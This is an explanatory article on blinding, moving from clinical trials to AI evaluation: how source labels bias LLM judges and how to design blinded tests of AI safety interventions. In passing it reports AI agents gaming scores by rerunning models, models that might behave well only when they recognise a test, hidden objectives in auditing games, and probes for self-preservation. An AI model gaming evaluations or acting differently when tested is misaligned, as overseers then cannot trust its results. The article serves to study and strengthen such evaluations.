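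The evidence on whether blinding drives patients away is mixed. Schulz and Grimes write that blinding can help to keep participants in a trial. In the trials described earlier, controls who knew their arm were more likely to drop out. But Anand and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of antipsychotic drugs in which drop-out was higher in placebo-controlled trials. Patients on a placebo may leave because their illness is untreated rather than because of the blinding. Comparing two active drugs with a double-dummy design would keep the blinding without leaving patients untreated.

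One contributor to the online discussion *Bias due to a lack of blinding* criticized the realism argument, comparing it to refusing to weigh the sugar for a cake because nobody uses scales to mix the batter. On this view, a trial is a measuring instrument and needn't resemble ordinary care. The comparison suits explanatory trials but not pragmatic ones.

A pragmatic trial can be realistic without accepting biased measurements. In the acne example, researchers could let people choose how to use their branded creams and then have a blinded assessor count the spots on photographs. The count would include any benefit from people using a trusted brand more consistently, but not their more generous judgment of their own skin.

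Porzsolt and Becker (2020), in *Re: Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, objected to MetaBLIND because they thought the selection of meta-analyses, discussed earlier, had distorted its results. Yet they too distinguish between experimental trials, where blinding is necessary, and studies of everyday care. Their criticism weakens the case for using MetaBLIND to justify open trials, but it does not refute the argument about realism.

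The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. In *Fool's gold?*, Anand and colleagues object to routine blinding of patients and doctors, but they want assessors blinded whenever possible, along with concealed allocation and objective outcomes. They cite an exaggeration of "up to 68%" from lack of blinding, but that figure matches the average, not the maximum, that Hróbjartsson's group found for unblinded assessors who used rating scales. It supports blinding assessors, which avoids most of the drawbacks the paper describes. Blinding a radiologist, for example, doesn't delay treatment or discourage people from joining the trial.

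The main disagreement is over trials whose primary outcome only the patient can report. Anand and colleagues would prefer a more objective outcome, but where none captures what patients care about, their alternatives to blinding offer little protection. They suggest that researchers decide case by case whether to blind, by asking whether the treatment is likely to have a placebo effect, whether people would behave differently if they knew the arm, and whether blinding is worth the harm and expense. These criteria favour blinding for a painkiller with few side effects and a cheap matching placebo, and an open trial with blinded assessors for a drug that needs frequent dose changes and aims to prevent deaths.

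## Do graders of AI output score differently when told which system produced it?

Some answers from an AI system are either right or wrong, but many need someone to judge them. A person can rate an answer on a scale or choose the better of two. Human judging is slow and expensive, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a large language model that scores or compares the outputs of AI systems, as the UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* explains. The judge receives the question, the answer and the scoring instructions in a prompt, and returns a score or a choice, often with a short reason.

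The prompt may also reveal where the answer came from, sometimes by accident. For example, *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) points out that a judge's earlier score can remain in the prompt when the judge grades a revised answer.

Researchers can test how knowing the arm affects judgments of text more easily than they can test how it affects judgments of patients. The medical reviews of observer bias had to compare two assessors, who often differed in more than whether they knew the arm. With text, researchers can show one judge the same words under two labels. An LLM judge can score each version in a separate session, with no record of its first score. A person might remember the text, so experiments on people may need a separate group for each label.

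Let *q* be the score that a judge would give a text without a label, and let *d* be the amount that a label adds or takes away. For two systems, A and B:

- difference with true labels = (*q*ᴬ − *q*ᴮ) + (*d*ᴬ − *d*ᴮ)
- difference when the same text carries each label in turn = *d*ᴬ − *d*ᴮ

The quality of the text cancels out of the second difference, leaving only the effect of the label, which is a form of detection bias (the term *m*₁ − *m*₀ in the first section). LLM judges can also score the same prompt differently from one run to the next, so a good experiment repeats each judgment to separate the label's effect from chance.

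### Labels that name a model

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a short blog post for each of ten titles, then judge all 30 posts. Each model judged the posts with no author labels, with the true labels, and with two sets of false labels. The table shows how often each model chose its own post as the best of the three for a title.

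| Judge | No label | True label | False label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 50% | 45% | 26% as "Gemini" |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 11% | 51% as "Claude" |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47% | 60% | 54% as "ChatGPT", 18% as "Gemini" |

Gemini chose its own posts 45% of the time when they were unlabelled, but 11% of the time when the same posts carried its name. The other two judges chose Gemini's unlabelled posts 7% to 12% of the time, so Gemini's unlabelled choices look like self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favour its own output.

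When judges in Saraf and colleagues' study saw posts with false labels, they seem to have responded to the reputation of each name rather than to whether the name was their own. Gemini gave more than half of its votes to whichever posts carried Claude's name. Saraf and colleagues write that, under one set of false labels, judges favoured the posts they took to be their own, but that explanation fits the votes less well.

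The labels changed the share of votes by up to 50 percentage points, but ratings of coherence, informativeness and conciseness by no more than 12 points out of 100. Choosing a winner can magnify a small bias. If three posts deserve ratings of 84, 83 and 82, a label that adds 3 points to the last one is enough to make it win every vote.

The experiment was small, and Saraf and colleagues report no significance tests. The percentages also imply that each judge voted many times on the same ten titles, which is less informative than the same number of votes on different titles.

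In an earlier experiment in *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether six judges would change their choice between two answers when they saw well-known model names instead of anonymous ones. The judges kept the same choice in 84% to 88% of cases when they saw the names, and in only 86% to 93% when nothing in the prompt changed. Repeated judgments are therefore needed to separate the effect of the names from the judges' ordinary inconsistency. The gap between the two rates was at most about six percentage points, and for one judge, GPT-4-Turbo, there was no gap.

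### "Your own" and "another language model"

When Claude grades a text labeled "Claude", the label identifies the text as its own but also carries a reputation. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated the two by using labels that didn't name a model. To remove differences in writing style, they had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each make 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The same models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence.

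In the first round, the judges saw no labels. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly.

Chae and colleagues therefore used a regression to adjust for how strict each judge was and how good each model's selections were. An average self-preference of 0.18 points remained. It fell to 0.003 (−0.05 to 0.06) when they left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had given almost everything similar scores. A judge like that can seem to favour its own work only because other judges rate that work poorly. They also ran an analysis that kept all ten judges and let self-preference differ between them. The average effect was not significant, but there was a lot of variation, so some judges may favour their own work while others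 mark it down.

This doesn't show that self-preference would disappear with ordinary text. The selections contained clues to their source, since a simple classifier identified the right model 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. But the judges may not have been able to use them, and writing style offers many more. Chae and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Removing the label from a text may therefore leave the judge unblinded, like a patient who recognises a drug by its taste.

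The second round tested the effect of the labels. For each judge, the team formed 40 pairs, each matching one of the judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had scored almost equally in the first round. The judge then rated every selection three times under each of the two labels.

| | Labelled "your own selection" | Labelled "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| Really the judge's own | 4.92 | 4.50 |
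| Really another model's | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The "own" label added 0.43 points on average, whoever had made the selection. The true source made almost no difference, as expected, because the selections had matched scores. All ten judges scored selections higher under the "own" label, by between 0.19 points (Llama 4 Maverick) and 0.65 points (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B).

Chae and colleagues also compared the labelled scores with the unlabelled ones. Six judges raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them. These patterns are less certain than the gap between the labels. The team chose the pairs using the unlabelled scores, so regression to the mean could have shifted the later scores under both labels.

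The bias also depended on which criterion the judge was scoring. In a follow-up with research proposals, scored from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Researchers therefore can't correct for the label by subtracting the same amount from every score.

### Human authors, experts and dates

Labels can also describe a source without naming a model. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six LLM judges to choose between two texts with invented labels. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from the ELI5 dataset and 100 pairs of stories from the creative-writing dataset LitBench. They ran each comparison twice, swapping the labels the second time.

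Suppose a judge chooses the first story in 60 of 100 pairs when the labels say a human wrote the first and an LLM wrote the second, but in only 44 when the labels are reversed. The shift towards the "human" label is 60 − 44 = 16 percentage points. The table gives this shift for the stories.

| Judge | Human over LLM | 2025 over 1950 | Educated over uneducated author |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
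| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 7 | 9 | 19 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 45 | 31 | 35 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25 | 29 | 74 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 25 | 71 | 65 |
| Llama3-70B | 11 | 14 | 46 |

All six judges favoured stories labelled as human over those labelled "LLM". The effect was smaller for factual answers. GPT-4o, for instance, shifted by 6 points on factual answers, compared with 16 on stories. Labelling a factual answer as written by an "expert" shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18 points relative to an unknown source, while labelling it as written by an ordinary human shifted them by 7. Labels giving the author's gender had no consistent effect.

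These are net shifts, so they can understate how many choices the labels changed, because opposite changes cancel out. The judge models are also older than those in Chae's experiment. Newer models may respond less to the same labels, though Chae's results show that they still respond to some kinds of label.

### Can a judge's explanation reveal the bias?

Marioriyad and colleagues also checked whether the judges' reasons mentioned the labels. The reasons mentioned source labels in no more than 2% of cases. Gemma-3-27B shifted by 45 points towards stories labelled as human but mentioned the source in 1.5% of its reasons.

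A judge's mention of a label doesn't prove that the label affected its choice either. The author's ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3-235B's reasons on factual answers, but its choices shifted by only 3 points. The date appeared in 57% of its reasons, and its choices shifted by 32 points towards the newer answers.

A judge model's written reasoning may not show whether a label affected its score. *Context Over Content* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the text the same and changed one sentence in the judge's instructions, about what would happen to the evaluated model. The sentence shifted verdicts, but DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did not acknowledge it in any of 4,560 judgments. To find out whether a label matters, researchers therefore have to change the label and compare the scores.

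### Human raters

People may not know what influenced their ratings. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and explain their choices. On 200 occasions, the next page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps. One participant rejected an answer about Venus, then praised it after the swap as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

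Wu did not test source labels, so the experiment can't show how much they would change human ratings. It does suggest that asking raters whether a label influenced them is a poor test, because some participants who described the swaps in a later questionnaire had reported none at the time.

In *Label effects* (2026), Sun and colleagues studied how authorship labels affect both people and LLM judges. Chae and colleagues report that Sun's team found LLM judges attend more closely to the label than to the content. The subtitle of *Label effects* refers to "shared heuristic reliance", meaning that people and LLM judges both use the label as a shortcut when deciding how much to trust a text. If so, replacing LLM judges with people would not remove the need to hide the source.

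### Would "this model received safety training" change a score?

None of these experiments gave judges that label. The closest is a test of *refinement-aware bias*, in which a judge scores a text differently after learning that someone has improved it. The safety label likewise tells the judge that somebody has tried to make the output better. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) includes this bias among the seven known biases its system starts with when searching for new ones. Its examples include telling the judge that experts have polished a text or that it is the third improved draft.

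Ye and colleagues had measured this bias in 2024. Six judges scored improved answers, first alone and then with the history of the improvement.

| Judge | Improved answer alone | With its history | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5.23 | 4.94 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 8.31 | 8.45 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 7.44 | 7.20 | −0.24 |
| GLM-4 | 7.64 | 7.73 | +0.09 |
| Claude-3.5 | 7.51 | 7.68 | +0.17 |
| Qwen2 | 7.29 | 7.39 | +0.10 |

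Four judges raised their scores and two lowered them, and the average change was almost zero. The history also included the original answer, so the label may not be the only cause of these changes. An improved answer may look better next to a weak original, or seeing the original may make judges notice faults that remain.

*Context Over Content* is closer in another way, because it covers evaluations of safety as well as general ability. But the sentence shown to the judge described what was at stake for the evaluated model, not what had been done to make it safer.

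Some evidence also suggests that LLM judges of safety are hard to influence. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they could learn from new information, but were generally unlikely to change their evaluations when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with what they already treated as safe. A judge might therefore ignore a safety label on a reply that it would confidently call harmful. The label might have more effect in doubtful cases, and when it agrees with the judge's existing tendencies.

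Using the label may be reasonable when deciding whether to trust a reply, but it biases a test of whether safety training worked. Suppose a reply is so ambiguous that a judge would put the odds of its being harmful at 1 to 1, or 50%. If safety training usually halves those odds, learning that the model had the training would change them to 1 to 2, or 33%. In a test, the judge would then be assuming that the training worked. Even if this particular training had done nothing, the trained model's ambiguous replies would seem less harmful than identical replies from the untrained model.

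The label could also lower the trained model's scores. A judge might look harder for dangerous details, or treat a cautious reply as an unnecessary refusal. The drop in feasibility scores in Chae's experiment shows that one label can raise some scores while lowering others, so a safety label might raise a model's harmlessness score and lower its helpfulness score.

### Estimating the effect of a label

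Researchers can measure a label's effect in the same analysis that compares the systems. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical framework for automated graders based on generalised linear models. Such a model predicts each score from a weighted sum of factors that might affect it, such as the system and the label. For scores from 1 to 10, the sum is a position on a continuous scale, which nine cut-offs divide into the ten possible scores.

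The framework already has terms for who graded an answer and which system produced it. Adding a term for the label gives:

φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × system + β₃ × label

Suppose there are two graders and two systems, only one of which received safety training. Let *system* be +1 for answers from the trained system and −1 for answers from the other. Let *label* be +1 when the prompt says the system had the training and −1 when it says the system did not. Moving either variable from −1 to +1 changes φ by twice its coefficient, so the effect of the training is 2β₂ and the effect of the label is 2β₃.

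If 2β₃ is 0.4, the "trained" label multiplies the odds of scoring above any given cut-off by e^0.4, or about 1.49. An answer with a 50% chance of scoring above 7 when labelled "untrained" would have about a 60% chance when labelled "trained".

This works only if some of the labels are false. When every label is true, *label* and *system* have the same value for every answer, and the equation becomes:

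φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + (β₂ + β₃) × system

The regression can then estimate only the sum of the two effects. Collecting more answers would not separate them, just as enrolling more patients would not remove the bias from an open-label trial. Chae and colleagues avoided this by showing each selection under both labels, and they included such a label term in their regression.

An interaction term between grader and label shows whether the label affects some graders more than others. A third condition with no label would show whether one label raises scores, the other lowers them, or both. This distinction matters for a grader like GPT-5.5, which penalised other models' work without rewarding its own.

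The framework also separates disagreement that changes the result from differences in strictness that affect both systems equally, like the medical assessors' leniency towards both arms. Dubois and colleagues use simulated scores to show that such differences can account for most of the disagreement between graders. A grader who takes two points off only for output labelled "untrained" is a much bigger problem, because the deduction affects only one system.

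Finally, researchers can decide in advance how small a label effect must be for them to ignore it. Dubois and colleagues mention a common range of −0.1 to 0.1 for standardised effects, which is about −0.18 to 0.18 on the scale of φ, using the factor of 1.81 from the first section. If the whole credible interval for 2β₃ lies inside that range, the label makes no practical difference. In Chae's experiment, the "own" label raised scores for how well the story elements depended on one another by 0.57 points. With a standard deviation of about 1.6, that is a standardised effect of about 0.36, well outside the range of −0.1 to 0.1.

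## How can a test of an AI safety intervention be blinded?

Removing the label from a transcript hides the arm from the grader, but earlier steps in the test can also bias the result. Suppose a company gives a chatbot extra training to refuse dangerous requests. To test this safety intervention, researchers send dangerous requests to the treated model and to a baseline, the same model without the extra training, and compare how often each gives a harmful reply. Before the replies are graded, people choose the requests, how hard to press and which replies to keep. If they know which model is which, they can change the result in ways that a blinded grader can't detect.

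### Who does what

The roles in a clinical trial have rough counterparts in a test of this kind.

| Clinical trial | Test of a safety intervention | What knowing the arm could change |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever chooses the patients and outcomes | Prompt writer | Which requests the models face |
| Care provider | Prober, who talks to the models | Effort, follow-up questions, when to stop |
| Data collector | Operator, who runs the models and saves the replies | Settings, repeat runs, which runs to keep |
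| Outcome assessor | Grader, either a person or an LLM judge | Verdicts on doubtful replies |
| Analyst | Analyst | Exclusions and choice of measure |

The people who developed the intervention may fill all of these roles. A developer who trained the model on dangerous requests disguised as role-play will naturally think of role-play when writing test prompts. The treated model will do well on them, though it might fail if the same request came disguised as a translation exercise. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner guarded against this when they had AI agents devise training methods to reduce failures such as deception. They hid one set of test questions from the agents and had a separate program score the trained models.

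Their study also shows how an operator can inflate a result. Of 1,601 methods the agents tried, 39 involved cheating, and in 26 of those the agent reran the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance. Even without cheating, picking the best of many noisy results exaggerates the gain. Chen and colleagues point out that their best method's score is biased upwards because it is the highest of roughly 150.

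In a test of an AI safety intervention, the model takes the patient's place. It doesn't usually rate its own outcome, so nothing closely matches a hopeful patient's pain score. But training might make a model better at recognising when it is being tested, and it could then behave well only in tests. When Chen and colleagues worked with larger models, they rejected any method that increased the models' awareness of being tested.

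### Probing one model harder than the other

Suppose a safety intervention does nothing, and either model has a 10% chance of giving a harmful reply each time a prober tries a new approach. The developer expects the baseline to fail, so she tries up to ten approaches on each dangerous topic. With the treated model, she tries five and concludes that the training has worked. The chance of at least one harmful reply on a topic is:

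- baseline: 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%
- treated model: 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

The useless intervention appears to reduce failures by 24 percentage points. A blinded grader would confirm the result, because the baseline did produce harmful replies on more topics. This is performance bias, and the remedy is to hide the assigned arm from the prober or limit how she can use that knowledge.

A fixed stopping rule removes part of the problem. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool in which an AI prober tries to draw out a particular behaviour, such as self-preservation. Each conversation continues until the prober succeeds or reaches the maximum number of turns. Chen and colleagues ran conversations of one, three and five turns with both trained and untrained models. Equal lengths mattered because their judge scored the worst behaviour anywhere in a conversation, so extra turns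 would have given a model more chances to fail.

Equal numbers of turns don't guarantee equal effort, since a prober can spend ten turns on weak questions. When Gupta and colleagues gave four AI probers the same scenarios, the results varied substantially with the prober. In one test, which compared an ordinary model with a version instructed to become increasingly peppy, the gap was about 1 point on a ten-point scale when GPT-5 did the probing and about 6 points with the other probers. A developer could therefore make a treatment look much more effective than it is by putting a weak prober on the treated model and a strong one on the baseline.

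Sending both models the same prompts leaves the prober no discretion, and Bloom allows this for conversations with a single question and answer. But real attackers adapt, and a fixed list of prompts won't test whether training withstands an attacker who changes tactics after each refusal. For interventions meant to withstand such attackers, a prober who doesn't know which arm each model is in is better than a script.

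### Two blinded comparisons

*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) blinded both the people who talked to the models and the people who graded them. The study compared Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with and without training on simulated first interviews with psychiatric patients, giving both versions the same instructions. For each of 60 invented patients, one of 32 psychiatrists played the patient in a text conversation with each version, in random order and 48 hours apart.

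Another 15 psychiatrists graded the transcripts, which contained nothing that identified the AI. Neither group knew which model was which. Different graders scored the two transcripts in each pair, so no grader could compare the two directly. The trained model scored higher in 46 of the 60 pairs on the outcome measure the team had chosen before unblinding.

Blinding the role-players mattered because they had a lot of discretion. At each turn, they decided whether the model had built enough trust or asked a good enough question for them to reveal a guarded fact, such as a previous treatment failure. A psychiatrist who knew she was talking to the trained model might have revealed the fact sooner, and the transcript would have shown a more successful interview.

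The study's main safety figures came from a different test, which used 256 simulated conversations designed to provoke mistakes. The trained model failed to treat a crisis as urgent in 12.9% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the untrained model. An automated grader from the Gemini family scored the conversations, so the blinded psychiatrists' verdict supports these figures only indirectly.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) blinded the grading in a much larger experiment. The experiment tested six models on four sets of safety questions, first directly and then inside three kinds of scaffold (software that organises how a model works on a task). One scaffold was a sort of safety intervention because it added a critic, a second copy of the model told to look for unsafe, biased or false content. Gringras registered the hypotheses and main analysis in advance, logged later changes,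 and analysed 60,112 scored replies. Before scoring, software gave each reply a random identifier and removed the model's written reasoning and anything that revealed the model or scaffold.

The critic lowered the overall share of safe replies by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as no practical difference. That average included a fall of about 8 points on questions about social bias and a rise of about 4 on questions that test truthfulness. A team that knew the arm assignments and had no registered plan could have reported either change as the main result.

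### Why some of the models should be untreated

A test can hide what was done to a model without hiding that something was done. In an auditing game like the one Anthropic ran in 2025, researchers train a model to pursue a hidden objective, and auditors examine it without being told the objective. The auditors therefore can't search for the answer they expect. But if they know that every model in the game has a hidden objective, they may read too much into an odd reply.

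Suppose auditors examine ten altered models and ten ordinary ones without knowing which are which, and report a hidden objective in eight of the altered models and six of the ordinary ones. Their detection rate of 80% is much less impressive given their false-alarm rate of 60%, which can be measured only by including ordinary models in the test.

Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on ten models, each instructed to show a different quirk, and on their ordinary counterparts. They hid the instructions from the AI prober and judge, then ran 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with its counterpart. The scores clearly separated the two for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one. If the team had tested only altered models, the high score for self-promotion would have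 looked like another success.

If a prober knows that every pair contains one model that received the safety intervention and one untreated baseline, she can compare the two and work out which is which. Including some pairs of two identical baselines makes her guess less certain. These pairs also show how large a difference chance and uneven probing can produce when no real difference exists. If the prober finds one of two identical models 8 points safer, a 10-point gain in another pair is weak evidence that the intervention works.

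### A protocol

The following steps combine these methods with the safeguards from clinical trials.

1. A coordinator who won't probe or grade sets up the treated model and the baseline with the same settings, and gives every conversation its own random code. If each model had a single code, one revealing reply would unblind all the others.
2. Someone who hasn't seen either model's replies writes the prompts. They include harmless requests, so that a model can't get a perfect score by refusing everything. The developers don't see the prompts until training is finished.
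3. The team writes down the main outcome, the grading instructions, the rules for unreadable replies, and the smallest gain that would matter.
4. Probers receive the coded models in random order, with the same number of attempts and the same stopping rule for each. Some pairs contain two baselines.
5. Software removes model names, hidden instructions and other traces of the arm. Graders then see the transcripts one at a time, in random order.
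6. After scoring each transcript, graders guess the arm and give a reason.
7. The analyst completes the main analysis before the coordinator reveals which arm is which.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends several of the same safeguards for changes to medical AI systems. The new version should be compared with the old one on cases that nobody used during development, with acceptance criteria set in advance. The assessors should not have helped choose the new version, and they should not know which system they are grading or what score an LLM judge has given.

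When people check a sample of an LLM judge's verdicts, their judgments are not independent if they see the verdicts first. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of mammograms in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

The grading instructions must be final before anyone sees results, because a developer who could adjust them after seeing both models' scores would have a great deal of freedom to choose the outcome. In an audit of software that writes medical notes, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

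A small team may not have enough people to fill every role. A script can do most of the coordinator's work, and setting equal limits on probing takes no extra staff. Independent prompt writers are harder to replace, because a developer who wrote the prompts would know what the model was trained on.

### Measuring what a label adds

A team that has already graded its transcripts with the labels visible can still estimate how much the labels contributed to the result. Suppose graders who knew the arms judged 26% of 500 baseline transcripts and 16% of 500 treated transcripts to be harmful, an apparent improvement of 10 percentage points. The team then has all 1,000 transcripts graded twice more, once labeled as baseline and once as treated, so half of the labels are false.

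Graders call these transcripts harmful 24% of the time when the label is "baseline" and 18% of the time when it is "treated". The transcripts are identical, so the 6-point difference comes from the label. That leaves 4 points of the original 10 for the intervention:

apparent gain = effect of the intervention + effect of the label = 4 + 6

This subtraction assumes the effects are additive, meaning that the label lowers the harmful rate by the same number of points whichever model wrote the transcript. The table shows one case where this is true and one where it isn't.

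| Transcript | Label | Harmful, additive case | Harmful, non-additive case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | "Baseline" | 26% | 28% |
| Baseline | "Treated" | 20% | 18% |
| Treated | "Baseline" | 22% | 20% |
| Treated | "Treated" | 16% | 18% |

Both cases have an apparent gain of 10 points, and in both the average harmful rate is 24% under the baseline label and 18% under the treated label. In the additive case, the intervention lowers the harmful rate by 4 points under either label. In the non-additive case, it lowers the rate by 8 points when graders believe they are reading the baseline and does not change it when they believe they are reading the treated model. The average reduction is still 4 points, but there is no reason to think that graders who see no label would find the same reduction. Researchers should therefore report the harmful rate for all four combinations of model and label,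 and preferably add a version without labels.

The size of the label effect may also depend on how common harmful replies are. A label can't take 6 points off a rate of 5%. It might instead multiply the odds by a constant, which would be (18/82) / (24/76) = 0.70 in this example. A rate of 5% would then fall to 3.5%, a drop of 1.5 points.

The remaining 4 points are also uncertain. Suppose 90 of the 1,000 transcripts were harmful only under the "baseline" label and 30 only under the "treated" label. If the transcripts are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the label effect is about 3.9 to 8.1 points. The interval for the intervention's average effect is about −0.6 to 8.6 points, so the test no longer clearly shows that the intervention works. Grading more transcripts would narrow the interval but wouldn't make the effects additive.

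### Does exact scoring need blinding?

A program that checks whether a model chose option B returns the same result whether or not anyone knows which arm the reply came from. Gringras scored 80.7% of the replies in the main experiment with programs like this and reasonably treated blinding as unnecessary for those replies. An LLM judge graded the rest, about 11,600 replies.

But whoever writes the program has to decide how it handles awkward cases. Some replies in the experiment contained no readable answer. When Gringras counted these as unsafe, one scaffold lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 1.6 points. When they were excluded, the same scaffold raised it by 0.6 points. Llama 4 tended to reason at length before answering, and taking the last answer in a reply rather than the first raised its accuracy on the bias questions from 76.7% to 93.0%. Each choice is defensible, so a developer who knows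 the arms could pick whichever one helps the treated model.

Bugs in the scoring program create a similar problem. In a smaller test of commercial agent software, Gringras's program sometimes read the word "I" at the start of a sentence as the answer "I". One product tended to reply in long sentences and another in single letters, so the bug widened the gap between their scores to 48 points. Correcting it reduced the gap to 15. Developers who know the arms may look for bugs only when the treated model does badly. They can avoid this by testing the scoring program before anyone compares the arms, using replies labeled with codes that hide the arm.

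Scoring refusals by keyword is even riskier. A program that searches for phrases such as "I can't help" is blind to the arm, but it gives a higher safety score to any training that teaches a model to use those phrases, even if the model then gives the dangerous instructions. Gringras compared a keyword-based classifier with an LLM judge on five exploratory findings. The classifier would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. In one case, the classifier showed a fall of 14.2 points where the judge showed a rise of 3.6.

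### When the treated model is recognisable

Safety training often changes how a model writes. If the treated model begins every refusal with the same apology, a grader will soon recognise its responses even without labels.

In Schmidgall's study, conversation length could have revealed which model was trained. The trained model's conversations had a median of 60 clinician turns, compared with 8 for the untrained model's. The same psychiatrist spoke to both models, so she could easily have noticed the difference and guessed that the more thorough interviewer was the trained one. The graders saw standardised transcripts, and only one from each pair, but they could still see how long each conversation was.

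Schmidgall and colleagues checked whether the trained model gained more in pairs where the difference in length was greater. The correlation was weak and not statistically significant (0.18, interval −0.09 to 0.43). This is only modest reassurance, because if graders recognised the trained model nearly every time and added the same bonus in each pair, the bonus wouldn't produce a correlation. A strong correlation wouldn't have proved bias either, because a longer interview can uncover more of a patient's history.

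Graders' guesses about which arm a reply came from, summarised with Bang's index, can show whether they recognise the arm. But graders may guess that a model had safety training because its reply is safe, so it helps to collect guesses on replies to harmless requests, where both models should be equally safe. If graders still identify the treated model, they must be recognising its style.

Researchers could then have another model rewrite every reply in a neutral style. But rewriting can remove a dangerous detail or add a warning, so someone would need to check a sample against the originals. Asking graders a narrower question also helps, because "Does the reply give a temperature for the reaction?" leaves less room for their opinion of the model than "How harmful is this reply?"

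A third option, modelled on the active placebo, is to train the baseline on harmless examples written in the same style as the safety training, so that both models apologise in the same way. This hides the arm from probers as well as graders, but the test then measures what the safety content adds to the style. If a polite refusal itself discourages people from pressing further, the comparison will leave that benefit out.

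### When graders need context

Some judgments require background information. Gupta and colleagues studied whether models favoured options connected with themselves, and they had to tell the AI evaluator which model it was testing so that it could recognise self-preference.

The model's name doesn't always reveal the arm, though. Gupta and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 showed less self-preference when it was allowed to reason more before answering. A grader comparing the two versions would need to know that both were Claude Sonnet 4, but not how much each had reasoned. In general, graders should receive whatever context is the same in both arms. For example, someone grading an AI-written medical note needs a record of the patient's visit, and that record is the same whichever system wrote the note.

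Blinding is harder when the intervention is part of the context a grader needs to judge the reply. Suppose the treated model has an extra instruction never to discuss medicines, and the grader must decide whether it refused too much. Showing the grader the instruction reveals the arm, but hiding it may lead the grader to mark a correct refusal as a fault. One solution is for the grader to score the reply for harm and usefulness without seeing the instruction. Once those scores are final, a second grader can check whether the reply followed the instruction.

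### What blinding leaves unchanged

Even with perfect blinding, a safety score can depend on how the questions are asked and marked. In a separate experiment with 4,400 evaluations, Gringras asked the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. Without the options, models scored 4.8 points higher on the bias questions and 19.6 points higher on resisting sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. A program marked the multiple-choice answers and an LLM judge marked the open ones, so these differences reflect the combined change in format and scoring.

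Such a shift cancels out of a comparison if it affects both arms equally, but it may affect them differently. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best in the multiple-choice version, while Claude Opus 4.6 did best in the open one. An intervention could likewise look helpful in one format and useless in the other, even if every grader is blinded.

The choice of judge also affects the measured effect. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of a prompt meant to reduce unsafe overconfidence in medical AI. One judge put the improvement at 24.7 points, and a judge from another model family put it at 13.1. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model, which could not have been detected from either safety score.

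In Schmidgall's simulated interviews, the trained model's advantage was 0.270 on a scale from 0 to 1 when a Gemini model graded it, and 0.165 when an OpenAI model did. A Gemini grader had also supplied the rewards during training, so the model may have learned what scores well with Gemini graders. Hiding the model's name wouldn't remove any advantage gained this way. A judge from another model family or a panel of people gives a better check. On the same 60 pairs of transcripts, the automated grader chose the trained model 55 times, while psychiatrists chose it 46 times.

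### The other meaning of "double-blind"

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the world's first double-blind AI evaluations. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluator can't see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and Google can't see the evaluator's test prompts. This differs from blinding in a trial because nobody hides which model is under test.

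If a developer sees the test prompts, the prompts may end up in the model's training data, on purpose or by accident, and make the next score too high. Evaluators could keep the prompts private by running the model on their own computers, but developers are reluctant to hand over such valuable weights.

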